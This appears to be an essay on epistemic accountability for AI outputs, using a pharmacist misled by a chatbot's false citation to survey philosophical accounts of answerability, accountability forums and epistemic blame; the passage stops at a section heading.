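# Epistemic Accountability and AI: Who Answers for What a System Concludes and Recommends

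## What it means to answer for a belief or a recommendation

People are epistemically accountable when they are open to challenge, and to a fitting response, over how well their beliefs, statements or advice meet standards of evidence and reasoning. This differs from accountability for harm. A doctor who correctly guesses a diagnosis has hurt nobody, but her colleagues can still ask what she based it on. Philosophers treat the idea as part of the theory of responsibility, while scholars of government separately study how officials explain themselves to parliaments and courts. Writers on AI draw on both literatures and often use "accountability" to mean different things.

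Suppose a hospital pharmacist is about to release two drugs for the same patient. She asks a clinical chatbot built on a large language model whether they are safe together. The reply is that they are, with a citation to a national prescribing guideline. The guideline exists, but it contains no such statement. The pharmacist releases both drugs without opening the guideline, tells the ward that the combination is fine, and advises staff to give them.

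The pharmacist now believes that the drugs are safe together, and she could have believed it without telling anyone. When she tells the ward, she makes an assertion, which means she presents the claim as true and commits herself to defending it if a nurse objects. Her advice to give the drugs is a recommendation, and whether it is justified depends on how likely her belief is to be true, what the patient could lose, and whether a safer drug was available. A pharmacist could reasonably be 95 per cent confident that a combination is safe and still be wrong to recommend it, if there is a 5 per cent chance of a fatal bleed. The assistant's reply has the form of an assertion and a recommendation, but whether it is either, and whether it expresses any belief, are open questions.

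Being wrong is also different from being at fault. *Knowledge and Attributability*, Boult's paper on the rules that govern belief, discusses several cases that show the difference. A man reads the time from a clock he knows to be very reliable, but it stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. He gets the time right by luck, so he does not know what time it is, but nobody would blame him. In an example from Robert Audi, a surgeon does everything anyone could expect and still loses the patient; he should feel regret but not guilt. A family doctor does not bother to read the latest findings in her field and makes a fatal error. She was not in a position to know it was an error, but she should have been.

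The pharmacist looks more like the family doctor, since she could have opened the guideline. If she had opened it and found the sentence there because of a publisher's misprint, she would have been wrong but not at fault. If the two drugs turn out to be harmless together, she was still at fault for not checking, even though she was right. She may have an excuse if, for example, the hospital told its staff to rely on the assistant and left them no time to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates excuses of this kind from exemptions. Others can still demand proper conduct from someone with an excuse, while an exemption, as for a small child, means that the demand was never reasonable.

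### Attributability, answerability, accountability

Much of the philosophical vocabulary goes back to Gary Watson, who argued in 1996 that responsibility has two "faces", attributability and accountability. An act or belief is attributable to a person when it reflects something about her, in particular what she values. Luvisotto (2023), in *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs*, retells Watson's example of a friend who gives up her ideals for a dull, secure job. Others may think she chose badly, even that she was a coward, but the choice is her own business and she owes no one an apology. Accountability is always to someone. People make demands on one another and respond adversely when others fail to meet them, and since those responses can hurt, it matters whether the demands are fair. Luvisotto applies the distinction to beliefs, and complains that writers on the subject have looked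 almost entirely at broken rules and neglected the way a belief can show someone to be foolish or dishonest.

David Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that a full theory of responsibility needs a third conception, answerability. He used that name for a view of Angela Smith's, and Smith welcomed it in a reply with the same title (2012). On her view, to be responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to demands to justify it, even if nobody happens to be in a position to make them. A man is not responsible for his height, because the question "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for causes. But someone who holds a belief usually takes something to count in its favour, even if she never thought it through, so it makes sense to ask for her reasons.

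All three senses apply to the pharmacist:

- Her failure to check is attributable to her if it reflects how little weight she gives to checking. A colleague who notices may think her careless and leave it at that. If someone had tampered with her screen so that a false guideline page appeared, the mistake would show nothing about her.
- She is answerable, because "What made you think that was safe?" is a sensible thing to ask her. "The assistant cited the guideline" is a reason, though a weak one, and others can assess it as a reason. An engineer's story of how the software came to print that citation would be an explanation of the other kind, like the causes of a man's height.
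- She is accountable because her profession demands that she check, and her employer or regulator may respond if she does not.

Smith thinks answerability is the only kind of responsibility, rather than one of three. Her best argument uses two of Shoemaker's own examples. In the first, George gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary although she dislikes them, and she is quietly disappointed. In the second, he has been having affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker holds that George is merely answerable for the flowers but accountable for the affairs. Smith changes the first story so that Martha finally loses her temper about the carnations. Nothing about George has changed, so it would be odd if he had acquired a new kind of responsibility.

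That argument seems right, but it works best against a definition of accountability as liability to sanctions. Smith notes that Shoemaker also defines accountability by the sort of norm that someone has broken. On that definition the difference does lie in George's conduct, because affairs, unlike carnations, break a basic demand of the marriage. Smith would call this a difference in seriousness. It hardly matters who is right in the pharmacist's case, since she can give reasons and has also broken a rule of her trade, but it matters a good deal for a machine. If every response of this kind presupposes answerability, as Smith believes, then a system from which nobody could sensibly demand reasons cannot be accountable at all, even if it is easy to switch off.

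### An actor and a forum

Scholars of public administration start from institutions instead of minds. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Mark Bovens complained that "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions. He proposed defining it narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

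Bovens's definition excludes press releases, which address nobody in particular and which nobody can question. It also excludes consultation before a decision, since the accounting comes after the fact. Bovens agrees with those who include the possibility of sanctions in the definition, because without it, he thinks, the actor is only providing information. He prefers the looser word "consequences" because an ombudsman in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but can still be very effective, and because "sanction" suggests only fault-finding, when forums often judge an actor favourably and even reward it. The consequences do not actually have to follow, and the forum does not have to impose them itself.

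The pharmacist fits Bovens's scheme easily. A professional body sets standards of practice, and a disciplinary tribunal can call her in, ask what she checked and decide whether she met those standards. The scheme does not depend on whether she deserves blame in any deep sense, and the actor can be an organisation as well as a person. Both features make the definition attractive to people who want to apply it to AI.

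Writers on AI have used "accountability" in incompatible ways, as Lechterman (2021) shows in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*. He borrows two terms from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Forensic accountability looks back at a bad event and asks who is to blame or must make amends. Agent accountability arises where one party delegates a task to another and monitors how it goes, as an employer does. Lechterman adds a possible third sense, accountability as a virtue, which is a standing disposition to welcome scrutiny and own up to failures. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, likewise distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. People who call for "more accountable AI" often mean the virtue, which causes confusion because the virtue earns praise, while being accountable in the forensic sense usually means trouble.

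Lechterman also reports that many philosophers think accountability requires responsibility, but some disagree. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders hold that an artificial agent can be accountable without being responsible, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Helen Nissenbaum holds that a person can be accountable for what her pet or her machine did without being responsible for it. Nissenbaum's view fits Bovens's definition of accountability, because an owner can appear before a forum and explain. Floridi and Sanders's view fits it badly, because deleting a program without first getting an account from anyone is a form of control, which Bovens distinguishes from accountability. Control includes orders, incentives and other ways of directing conduct that involve no explaining or justifying.

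Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the actor–forum relation to AI most directly. His model is Clause 61 of Magna Carta, under which the barons of England elected twenty-five of their number who could bring complaints to the king, claim redress and, if he refused, use force. In Kun's version an AI agent takes the king's place, and its tasks can include giving advice, such as which coffee machine to buy. A user delegates a task to the AI, and a forum requests an explanation and gets a response. Discussion, judgement and sanction follow, and finally the AI is updated. Kun writes, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability," and by that measure he finds that much of today's AI is not accountable.

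Kun's chapter is less clear about who the actor is. In the chain, the AI responds to the forum. When he describes accountable AI in prose, the forum puts its questions *about* the AI to "a responsible party", such as a developer or a company. In the drug case, the pharmacist could type a complaint into the assistant and get back an apology and a corrected answer. Or the hospital could write to the vendor, get an explanation from an engineer and threaten to cancel the contract. The second exchange plainly meets Bovens's definition. The first resembles it, but whether it meets the definition depends on whether the apology is an account and on what the assistant has to lose. Kun's last step does not settle this, because a company can update a model with or without a complaint.

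### Five blanks

Lechterman's test for a working relationship of accountability is agreement on "who owes an account to whom for what and according to what standards". The consequence that Bovens and Kun insist on is a fifth element. The sources agree on most of the five. *Holding others responsible* starts from Watson's remark that responsibility is a three-part relation, in which someone is responsible to others for something. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* says that accountability includes setting standards both for conduct and for the reasons given for it.

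| Blank | The pharmacist | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | She does, under her own licence | The system, its developer, the hospital that bought it, or the pharmacist again |
| For what? | Believing and passing on a claim that she had not checked | A reply whose citation does not support it |
| To whom? | Her supervisor, the regulator, the patient | The user who typed the question, or the customer who pays for the service |
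| By what standard? | Check the source before relying on it | Perhaps the same rule, perhaps an error rate in a contract |
| With what consequence? | Retraining, discipline, colleagues who trust her word less | A correction, an update, withdrawal from use |

The middle column almost fills itself in, because a profession settled those answers long before the case arose. In the right-hand column nearly every entry is a choice between alternatives. Lechterman traces accountability gaps to two sources: people disagree about the terms of the relationship, or they agree and then fail to uphold them. The assistant's case has the first problem before anyone reaches the second. (Some philosophers suspect that for certain machine errors the first blank has no correct entry at all, and call this a responsibility gap.)

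Being accountable to one forum does not make an actor accountable to another. Lechterman cites a finding that the World Bank is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, a vendor could explain every error to a hospital's purchasing department while patients have no one to contact.

The fourth blank, the standard, makes the relation epistemic. A civil court could judge the same release of the same two drugs by whether it caused injury, and the hospital's accountants could judge it by cost. Epistemic accountability needs a standard about evidence, which someone can breach even if the patient stays well. No procedure supplies that standard by itself. Lechterman argues that accountability mainly serves to verify compliance with principles that people have already settled. Pharmacists have a rule about checking sources,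 but people still have to decide whether it covers software that generates citations.

### Why transparency and reliability are not enough

Suppose the hospital publishes the assistant's complete logs, and they show that the software never retrieved the guideline. The logs are valuable evidence for a forum, but nobody has yet had to explain anything. Bovens calls openness a very important prerequisite for accountability but not a form of it, since openness need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum. Disclosure may not inform people either. Lechterman reports that when Reddit released code showing how its content moderation worked, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it. The patient's privacy is also a reason not to publish the logs.

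Or suppose that the assistant answers 999 of every 1,000 drug questions correctly. The pharmacist then has much better grounds for relying on it, and perhaps a full excuse for not opening the guideline. Reliability affects what it is reasonable to believe, but it does not determine who has to explain the one wrong answer. Someone can also be accountable without being reliable, such as a trainee who makes frequent mistakes and has to defend each one to a supervisor.

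If a vendor promises an error rate in a contract, that rate becomes a standard for which the vendor answers to the hospital. The vendor can meet that standard for the year even if the system gave the wrong answer for this patient, and someone else, most likely the pharmacist, will have to explain that answer to the ward.

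## How answering for beliefs differs from moral responsibility for actions

The pharmacist chose to release the drugs and to tell the ward that they were safe together, but she did not choose to believe it in the same way. She believed it because she read a confident reply with a citation. If someone had offered her £100 to believe the opposite, she could not have done so by trying, although she could easily have *said* the opposite or put the drugs back on the shelf. So it is not obvious that she has to answer for the belief as well as for her actions.

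Osborne, in *A Social Solution to the Puzzle of Doxastic Responsibility*, sets out the difficulty as three claims ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"). Slightly reworded, they are:

- It is sometimes right to hold people responsible for their beliefs.
- Nobody is responsible for anything without having voluntary control over it.
- Nobody has voluntary control over beliefs.

Any two of these claims rule out the remaining one. A few philosophers reject the first and conclude that perhaps nobody is responsible for what they believe; Osborne lists Neil Levy among them. Another minority, including Carl Ginet and Matthias Steup, rejects the third. Pamela Hieronymi (2009) reports in *Believing at Will* that many philosophers, perhaps most, think people cannot believe at will, and that many of these regard the inability as a deep fact about belief rather than a quirk of human psychology. If they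 are right, we must reject or at least weaken the second claim.

### Control over inquiry

The puzzle goes back to William Alston, who attacked the idea that a justified belief is one that breaks no rules. He argued that rules permitting, requiring or forbidding beliefs seem to presuppose that people have effective voluntary control over what they believe, though not necessarily direct control. *Against Doxastic Compatibilism* concludes more broadly that, if Alston's argument works, it threatens responsibility for belief altogether.

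Alston did think that people have a good deal of indirect control over their beliefs. Antti Kauppinen quotes his list of examples in *Epistemic Norms and Epistemic Accountability*. A person can decide how long to consider a question, where to look for evidence and whether to ask other people. Over a longer period, she can train herself to be more critical of gossip or less subservient to authority. Richard Feldman gives an example of a cruder method, in which someone who wants to believe that the lights are off can get up and flip the switch.

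This fits the pharmacist well, since she could have opened the guideline and, if she had, would probably not have believed the assistant. But indirect control makes her responsible for her belief only in the way that she is responsible for the state of her flat. Hieronymi (2008), in *Responsibility for Believing*, objects that people seem to answer for their beliefs more directly than that. Suppose a second pharmacist studies the guideline for twenty minutes and consults two colleagues. She learns that three patients in forty had a serious bleed, and she concludes that the combination is safe because most patients were fine. Her inquiry was diligent, but her colleagues will want to question her conclusion. Indirect control covers only how she maintains her beliefs, so it can't explain why she answers for that conclusion.

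Alston argued that even if people are to blame for beliefs they could have avoided by inquiring better, being free of such blame is not the same as being justified, because it does not reflect how well someone does at believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. A person can do everything in her power and still believe something on terrible grounds.

### Answering for a settled question

Hieronymi's own solution borrows from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. If someone does something intentionally, it makes sense to ask her "why?" as a request for reasons. The question makes sense even if she had no particular reason, just as "How much money do you have in your pocket?" makes sense when the answer is "none". It fails to make sense only if an assumption behind it is false, as the question about money would if she had no pockets. Hieronymi suggests that the assumption behind "why?" is that the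 person has settled a question. Someone who does the dishes has settled whether to do them. In the same way, someone who believes that the butler did it has settled whether he did, so it makes sense to ask for her reasons.

The same account explains why believing is not voluntary. People can decide on a voluntary act for any reason they think counts enough in its favour. They can rearrange the furniture to save space, to spite a spouse or because they are bored. But they cannot settle whether the butler did it on the grounds that they are bored. Someone who badly wants to believe that a friend never betrayed her could take a pill that erases the memory, but the voluntary act is taking the pill, and the belief is its result. Nor can people settle a question about drugs on the basis of the £100, because money is not evidence about drugs.

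Hieronymi concludes that beliefs are a central example of what people are responsible for because they embody a person's own view of what is true, which is also why they are not voluntary. Sneezes are involuntary too, but they do not embody a person's answer to any question.

Smith's similar account of answerability covers attitudes that reflect and respond to a person's judgements, a connection she calls rational control. According to Osborne, she means only that attitudes change with judgements when the person is rational. But people often fail to adjust their attitudes this way. A man may clearly see that the evidence is against his belief and still hold it, and his irrationality hardly excuses him.

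If people answer even for beliefs that fail to respond to their own judgement, the term "control" does little to explain why they answer for them. Osborne proposes to drop it, noting that philosophers have distinguished intrinsic, rational, evaluative, reflective, attitudinal, guidance and deliberative control, with little agreement about how to apply the term. He instead requires that a belief connect with the person's evaluative judgements or her dispositions to reason, and that she did not acquire these in a way that bypassed her reason. A belief that a hypnotist planted may fail this test, but a strange origin alone is not enough to fail it. Osborne imagines someone who loses many beliefs through brain damage and gets them back from an advanced neural computer program. If she now holds them as she did before, she can answer for them.

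Osborne thinks this explains why it makes sense to ask for someone's reasons, but not why that person owes anyone a reply. People who are merely imprudent can tell their critics to mind their own business. People asked about their beliefs often cannot, because people depend on one another for information and bad information hurts them. This dependence can be one-sided, as when the public relies on weather forecasters. The duty to reply also has limits, and a person may not owe a stranger reasons for a deeply private belief.

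Rik Peels objects that views of this type are not accounts of responsibility at all. He argues that responsibility implies that blame might be appropriate, and that blame implies that the person could have done better, which requires at least some influence over the outcome. Osborne replies that someone can be responsible without being open to blame. Colleagues can excuse someone whose ignorance was not her fault and still ask for her reasons and criticise her reasoning. That is a good answer for anyone who already separates responsibility from blame, but Peels does not, and Osborne concedes that they disagree about the basic structure of responsibility. Progress depends on finding a response to bad reasoning that is more than a negative assessment but does not amount to blame.

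### The driver who still has to pay

On Kauppinen's view, a norm is epistemic if it is fitting to trust someone less as a source of information for breaking it. He argues that this loss of trust can be fair even when the person could not help what she believed.

Kauppinen's main illustration comes from the law. A man has a few drinks, which a reliable friend has told him are very weak. He does not feel drunk, so he decides to drive home. But he is over the limit, he drives erratically, and the police catch him. Kauppinen thinks the man has a moral excuse, so it would be unfair to resent him, but no legal excuse, so he should pay the fine. The fine does not imply that he has a bad character.

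Whether something excuses a person depends on what the response they would be excused from is about. Lack of control excuses people from resentment because it shows that they meant no harm. It does not excuse them from a loss of trust, because it does not show that they are trustworthy. Kauppinen's example is a man who grew up in a bizarre, isolated community and picked up very bad habits of reasoning. The habits are not his fault, but nobody should rely on what he says. By contrast, a student whose famous logic professor has taught him one faulty pattern of inference has a real epistemic excuse, since the mistake does not reflect how he usually forms beliefs.

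The example of the driver fined regardless of fault shows that an excuse can work against one response and fail against another, but not that it is fair to distrust people for beliefs they couldn't control. Legislators often set penalties without regard to fault because that deters people and keeps trials short, so the driver could reasonably complain that his fine is lawful but unfair. Comparing what each excuse has to prove does show that such distrust is fair, or comes close, because "I couldn't help believing it" is no reason to take someone's word.

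Control still plays a part in Kauppinen's account, though. He asks what the point is of *showing* distrust to someone who cannot change her beliefs at will. He answers partly that accountability is not only about changing people, and that it makes sense to blame a dictator who will take no notice. He also appeals to Alston's idea of indirect control, since people who notice that others have stopped believing them may start to check their sources. He leaves open a more modest position, on which epistemic norms govern only assertion, inference and deliberation, while beliefs are just better or worse.

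### Clifford's shipowner and four advisers

W. K. Clifford's 1877 essay "The Ethics of Belief" contains the classic case of a belief that someone should not have held. A shipowner doubts that his old ship is seaworthy, but he talks himself out of his doubts and sends it to sea full of emigrants, who drown. Clifford thought that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had come home safely, and concluded that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

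Clifford's shipowner both reasoned badly and wrongly risked other people's lives. Kauppinen suspects that this overlap led Clifford to treat epistemic norms as a kind of moral norm, and he gives several reasons against doing so. The evidence can support one belief when a different one would be kinder or more useful. Some bad reasoning is harmless, and the case for following the evidence does not depend on whether doing so makes anyone happy.

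Small changes to the story show that the epistemic and moral faults can occur separately. If a dock strike had kept the ship in port, the owner would have reasoned just as badly without drowning anyone. If he had known the ship was rotten and sent it out anyway for the insurance money, his reasoning about the ship would not have been at fault. Clifford also argued that careless belief damages the shared stock of knowledge, so he would probably deny that any careless belief is entirely harmless. Osborne's argument from dependence descends from Clifford's. It is a good reason to care about epistemic faults, but it does not make them moral faults.

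The same separation works for people who give advice:

| Adviser | What happens | Epistemic fault? | Moral fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless and right | She calls two drugs safe together without checking, and they are. | Yes | Yes, for the risk she took with the patient |
| Careful and wrong | She checks the guideline, which contains a misprint, and calls a dangerous combination safe. | No | No |
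| Careless and harmless | She tells friends in the pub, on no evidence, that the hospital's first pharmacist was a monk. He was not, and nobody acts on it. | Yes | No |
| Knowledgeable and lying | She has read all the trials, knows that the combination is dangerous, and calls it safe because the manufacturer pays her. | Not in what she believes | Yes |

The liar's row is the most debatable. Kauppinen points out that a liar might be a superb reasoner, so discovering the lie is a reason to doubt her honesty, not her competence. That is true of her beliefs, but her statement goes against all the evidence she has. Many philosophers hold that an epistemic norm requires people to assert only what they know; if they are right, she has broken it. Kauppinen replies that the rule against lying has a moral justification and attracts moral blame. Both views can be correct, since the same lie can break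 an epistemic norm and a moral one.

### Recommendations

A recommendation is an act, so the puzzle about control does not arise. The pharmacist can give or withhold her advice for any reason that seems good enough to her, including a bribe. But the advice rests on a judgement about whether the drugs are safe, and she cannot reach that judgement for just any reason. She needs evidence to justify her belief that the drugs are safe, and to justify telling the ward to give them, she must also explain the risks and alternatives.

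She could do well on either question and badly on the other. A well-founded belief that the drugs are harmless can still lead to reckless advice if the small remaining risk is a fatal bleed. Or she might believe for no good reason that the drugs are harmless, but still give sound advice by recommending a cheaper and better-tested drug instead.

Osborne gives two reasons why beliefs matter as well as acts, even if beliefs hurt no one until someone acts on them. People can be responsible for earlier links in a causal chain as well as for the last one, and beliefs also help to justify or excuse acts. The nurse who gave the drugs on the pharmacist's word has an excuse if it was reasonable to believe the pharmacist, but much less of one if the pharmacist was visibly guessing. In practice, a forum has to judge the belief behind a recommendation before it can judge the recommendation itself.

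Advice also has its own rules. In an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, an oncologist called Matilda correctly tells her patient Derek that he has pancreatic cancer. Her only basis is the word of a very competent colleague, who reviewed his scans but had no time to tell her more than the diagnosis. Lackey thinks Derek would rightly resent hearing this from a doctor who cannot offer any support for it, and infers that Matilda has broken an epistemic norm. Kauppinen answers that resentment is a form of moral blame, so it is evidence of a moral norm. He suggests one that applies to help in general, which is that people should not assert something they cannot back up when the hearer has a legitimate interest in knowing the reasons.

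The pharmacist is worse off than Matilda, who at least knew that what she said was true. But suppose the hospital replaces the assistant with one as dependable as Matilda's colleague. The pharmacist would then have good reason to believe its answers and may commit no epistemic fault in passing them on. If she cannot tell the ward why the drugs are safe, though, she may still be letting down a nurse who needs the reasons.

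### Diligent people with false beliefs

The careful adviser who relied on a misprint committed neither fault. Most writers on epistemic blame would not hold her responsible for her mistake, because it reveals nothing bad about her as a believer, such as laziness or dogmatism. Buckley (2025), in *On the Relevance of Self-Disclosure for Epistemic Responsibility*, argues that epistemic responsibility does not require any such defect.

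Buckley compares two people who deny that humans are changing the climate. Stubborn Sam has plenty of evidence available but does not consider it carefully. Diligent Doug lives in a community whose leaders have cut off all outside evidence. He wants the truth, goes to the library often, and draws the conclusion that the evidence there supports. Buckley agrees that nobody should blame Doug. But outsiders who come across Doug's posts should not take his word about the climate, and Buckley counts this as holding him accountable. On Buckley's reading, Kauppinen would excuse Doug just as he would excuse the logic professor's student.

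One objection is that people would treat a faulty thermometer no differently from Doug. Buckley accepts that "mere differential reliance" is the right attitude to broken instruments and to someone talking in his sleep, but he denies that it is right for Doug, whose reason is working perfectly. Doug still takes part in the practice of telling and being told things, and his false beliefs violate its standards.

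That reply shows that Doug is the kind of being others can hold accountable, but not that they are doing so when they discount what he says. They would discount a library book from his town on the same grounds. It is also hard to name a rule that Doug has broken, since he followed the evidence. Buckley needs a rule against false belief as such, but many people would treat avoiding false belief as a measure of success rather than something anyone can demand of Doug.

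Buckley also mentions a more convincing response. If Doug left his community, a friend or teacher could show him the missing evidence and expect him to reconsider. This would hold him to an epistemic norm without blaming him, which nobody can do to a book. So Buckley seems right that accountability does not require a defect in the person, though it does require someone who can respond to a challenge.

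### One obstacle fewer for AI

If Hieronymi, Osborne and Kauppinen are right, an AI system's lack of free will and ill will is irrelevant to whether it can be held epistemically accountable. People do not choose their beliefs either, and trusting someone less does not imply that she is malicious. Buckley drops the demand that a belief reveal something *bad* about the believer, which helps the case for holding AI systems accountable, but he still assumes that the belief must be the believer's own in a way that an itch is not.

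Each of these philosophers also relies on a condition other than control. Hieronymi requires that someone has settled a question, and it is disputed whether there is any belief behind the drug assistant's reply. Osborne's condition was designed for human beings with a history of reasoning, and it is unclear whether a language model meets it. Training installed all of the model's dispositions, so one could say that none of them came through its own reason. One could also say that training did not bypass anything, since there was no earlier reasoner to bypass, and that a child's upbringing is not so different.

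Kauppinen distinguishes norms from standards that merely rank things as better or worse. A grocer can grade apples by colour, but the apples are not accountable for being red. He suggests keeping no credibility score for anyone who is exempt from epistemic norms because she lacks the capacity to follow them. A hospital that records its AI assistant's error rate is grading the assistant as the grocer grades apples, though it may look as if it is keeping a credibility score.

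After the false citation, the hospital could stop using the assistant for drug questions, as it would stop using a thermometer that reads two degrees high. It could stop relying on the pharmacist too, or it could show her the guideline and ask what she now thinks. A user can also paste the guideline into the assistant and will probably get a corrected answer. This makes the assistant different from the thermometer only if the new answer expresses a judgement that the assistant has revised for a reason. If the answer is only a different output from a different input, the assistant is still like the thermometer, even if answering for a belief does not require control over it.

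## How people are held to account for bad reasoning

The historian James Holland tells a story about British pilots who landed at a French airfield in May 1940. They saw a German bomber approaching while a French fighter practised aerobatics overhead, and they urged the colonel in charge to warn its pilot. He refused, because the pilot was authorised only to do aerobatics that day. Kauppinen thinks this is obviously an urban legend about French bureaucrats, and that a military historian should not have repeated it without comment. He thinks readers should put less trust in the rest of what Holland says, though he doesn't accuse him of lying.

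His theory of epistemic accountability is an attempt to explain what kind of response this is.

### Norms and how to tell them apart

A norm is a rule that someone is accountable for following. A standard can also apply to things that aren't accountable for meeting it, such as a grocer's apples, a heart, or perhaps a visual impression, which can represent the world well or badly. A heart ought to beat efficiently, but nobody criticises it for beating badly. Anyone who thinks there is a norm requiring true or well-supported beliefs therefore has to show both that such beliefs are better than others and that people are accountable for falling short of it.

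People usually hold someone to account by imposing a sanction. Kauppinen uses the word broadly to mean any response that would tend to make people follow the norm if they knew about it and reacted as most people do. Forming a bad opinion of someone can be enough. A sanction need not work every time, since some people don't care what others think, and some do the opposite out of spite.

Excuses and exemptions protect people from sanctions, and Kauppinen ties both to the abilities a person needs to follow the norm. A person has an excuse if something impaired or bypassed those abilities, and is exempt if they lack them altogether. When Kauppinen's daughter was one, she was exempt from blame for hitting her brother because she didn't understand that it was wrong and may not have known that it hurt.

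Kauppinen distinguishes epistemic norms from moral, legal and social ones by what happens to people who break them. Other ways of sorting norms are harder to apply. Subject matter doesn't separate them, because theft breaks both moral and legal norms, and origin doesn't either, because the same village elders could lay down both laws and customs. People could perhaps sort norms by what justifies them, but they disagree about what does, and a rule against free-riding might have the same justification whether it is a law, a custom or a moral demand. The responses to breaking norms differ more clearly. Breaking a law leads to a fine or prison, breaking a social norm leads to ridicule or shunning, and moral wrongs merit resentment, indignation or guilt. If there are epistemic norms, there should be a response that fits breaking them and nothing else.

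### Speculative Sam

Most bad reasoning also puts somebody's money or health at risk, so it is hard to tell which response is to the reasoning alone. To isolate that response, Kauppinen imagines a case with nothing at stake. Speculative Sam, talking about Ukraine in the pub, announces that Putin will attack with the full force of the Russian army before the winter is over. When his friends ask for evidence, he offers only common knowledge and a claim to understand the Russian soul. He sincerely believes what he says.

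(Russia did launch a full-scale invasion in February 2022, four years after Kauppinen published the example. If Sam had made his announcement that winter for the same reasons, he would have been right and just as badly informed.)

It would be silly to resent Sam, who has shown no ill will towards anyone. But there is something wrong with how he handles evidence, at least tonight, and his friends can respond to that by reducing their epistemic trust in him. Epistemic trust in someone has three components:

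- a disposition to believe something just because that person believes it or sincerely says it;
- a willingness to inquire together with that person;
- an attitude of confidence, which includes a tendency to feel let down if what they said turns out to be false.

A colleague who refuses to believe anything until the evidence is overwhelming may be right about everything he believes and still be a hopeless research partner. Trusting someone's honesty is also different from trusting their knowledge, since a well-informed person can lie.

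Losing this kind of trust is unpleasant enough to work as a sanction. Kauppinen borrows from Miranda Fricker, who studies how prejudice makes people believe some speakers less than they deserve. People whom nobody believes are no longer equals in the conversation, and others may start treating them like children. They lose opportunities, and if they face a false criminal charge they may lose much more. These harms are unjust when prejudice causes them, but they are still harms when the person has earned them. The sanction is usually mild and automatic, perhaps no more than a raised eyebrow.

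Kauppinen notes that people sometimes let influential members of their profession know that they no longer trust them, even though keeping quiet would be safer. This suggests that lowering trust is not merely self-protection.

### A low score and no score

Under Kauppinen's more exact definition, a norm is epistemic if breaking it makes it fitting, other things being equal, to hold someone accountable by reducing epistemic trust in them, unless they have an epistemic excuse or exemption. A fuller version includes all three components of trust and adds that people in the right position may show the person that they have reduced it. "Other things being equal" allows for exceptions such as historians who died long ago, friends whom nobody trusted in the first place, or a teacher who keeps trusting a weak student to encourage him.

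The definition requires that people reduce their trust *as a way of holding someone accountable*. If it required only that people rely less on whatever falls short, accuracy would be an epistemic norm for thermometers, because people rely less on inaccurate ones.

Exempting someone from accountability is different from giving them a low credibility score. In moral philosophy, P. F. Strawson described an "objective" attitude that people take towards those they do not hold responsible and see as needing management, treatment or training. Kauppinen's epistemic counterpart to this attitude is to keep no credibility score for exempt people. A nurse who hears a delirious patient say that there are cats on the ceiling records it in his chart as a symptom and does not lower his score. A trainee who keeps getting doses wrong does have a low score, but the nurse will still argue with him, and he can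 regain her trust by getting doses right.

In both cases the nurse checks before acting on what she hears, so an onlooker might not notice the difference. The difference is still serious for the person concerned, and Kauppinen calls it a grave injustice to deny someone a score without sufficient reason.

### Two theories of epistemic blame

Kauppinen regards blame as moral and denies that reduced trust is a form of it. Several other philosophers think there is a distinctively epistemic kind of blame, and Boult's survey of the debate, *Epistemic Blame* (2021), describes a theoretical use they have for it. On some demanding theories, no false belief is justified, so a wishful thinker and the victim of a careful deception are both unjustified in their false beliefs. Defenders explain the difference between the two by saying that only the wishful thinker is to blame.

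Blame has to be more than a negative evaluation. Pamela Hieronymi wrote that it has a characteristic "sting", "force" and "depth". People rarely feel resentment or indignation about poor reasoning, yet many epistemologists have assumed that epistemic blame consists of something like these emotions, which would be the simplest explanation of its sting. *There is a Distinctively Epistemic Kind of Blame* (Boult, 2020) gives the example of a colleague who forms beliefs about Prince Harry's love life by reading the tabloids. It's hard to imagine why resentment would be a fitting response.

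Jessica Brown's theory allows for calmer blame. She adapts George Sher's theory of moral blame, in which a belief and a desire together cause the reactions people associate with blame. In the epistemic version, as Boult describes it in *The Significance of Epistemic Blame* (2021), the blamer believes that someone has "believed badly", meaning that they culpably broke an epistemic norm, and wishes that they had not. This inclines her to react by, for example, getting annoyed, rebuking the person, or pointing out the reasons they missed. Brown allows that the wish can be very weak, or that other desires can outweigh it, which would explain why epistemic blame is milder and rarer than moral blame.

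Boult's objection, which he takes from Angela Smith's criticism of Sher, concerns a mother whose son has culpably failed to study carefully for an exam. She knows he is at fault and wishes he had done better because his life will now be harder, but she is only sad. Brown can correctly reply that the mother does not blame him, since she lacks the inclinations that blame consists of, but he must then explain why the same belief and desire lead to blame in one parent and sadness in another. Rivals are also a problem for the theory, since people can blame a rival for a stupid mistake and be delighted that he made it.

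Boult's own theory adapts T. M. Scanlon's view that blame is a change in a relationship. People who depend on one another for information have what Boult calls an epistemic relationship, made up of intentions and expectations about one another as thinkers. When it goes well, each intends to believe the others unless given good reason not to, and expects them to be worth believing. More specific relationships, such as that between teacher and student, involve further expectations. Judging someone epistemically blameworthy means judging that they have fallen short of what a good relationship of this kind requires, and blaming them means changing one's intentions or expectations to fit that judgement.

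In the drug case, a nurse on the ward expects the pharmacist to check her advice before giving it. If the nurse learns that the pharmacist didn't open the guideline, she may judge that the pharmacist has let the ward down and decide to look up drug combinations herself. On Boult's theory, the nurse has then blamed the pharmacist, even if she feels little emotion about it.

People can also damage the relationship by failing to believe others. In one of Fricker's examples, Herbert dismisses what Marge tells him because he thinks women are emotional and irrational. Boult holds that Marge can blame him epistemically as well as morally. One odd result of Boult's theory is that a shopper who sees a cashier do something intellectually careless, and resolves to trust him a little less, counts as blaming him. Boult accepts this and says his theory may revise the ordinary idea of blame somewhat.

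### Smartt's objections and the replies

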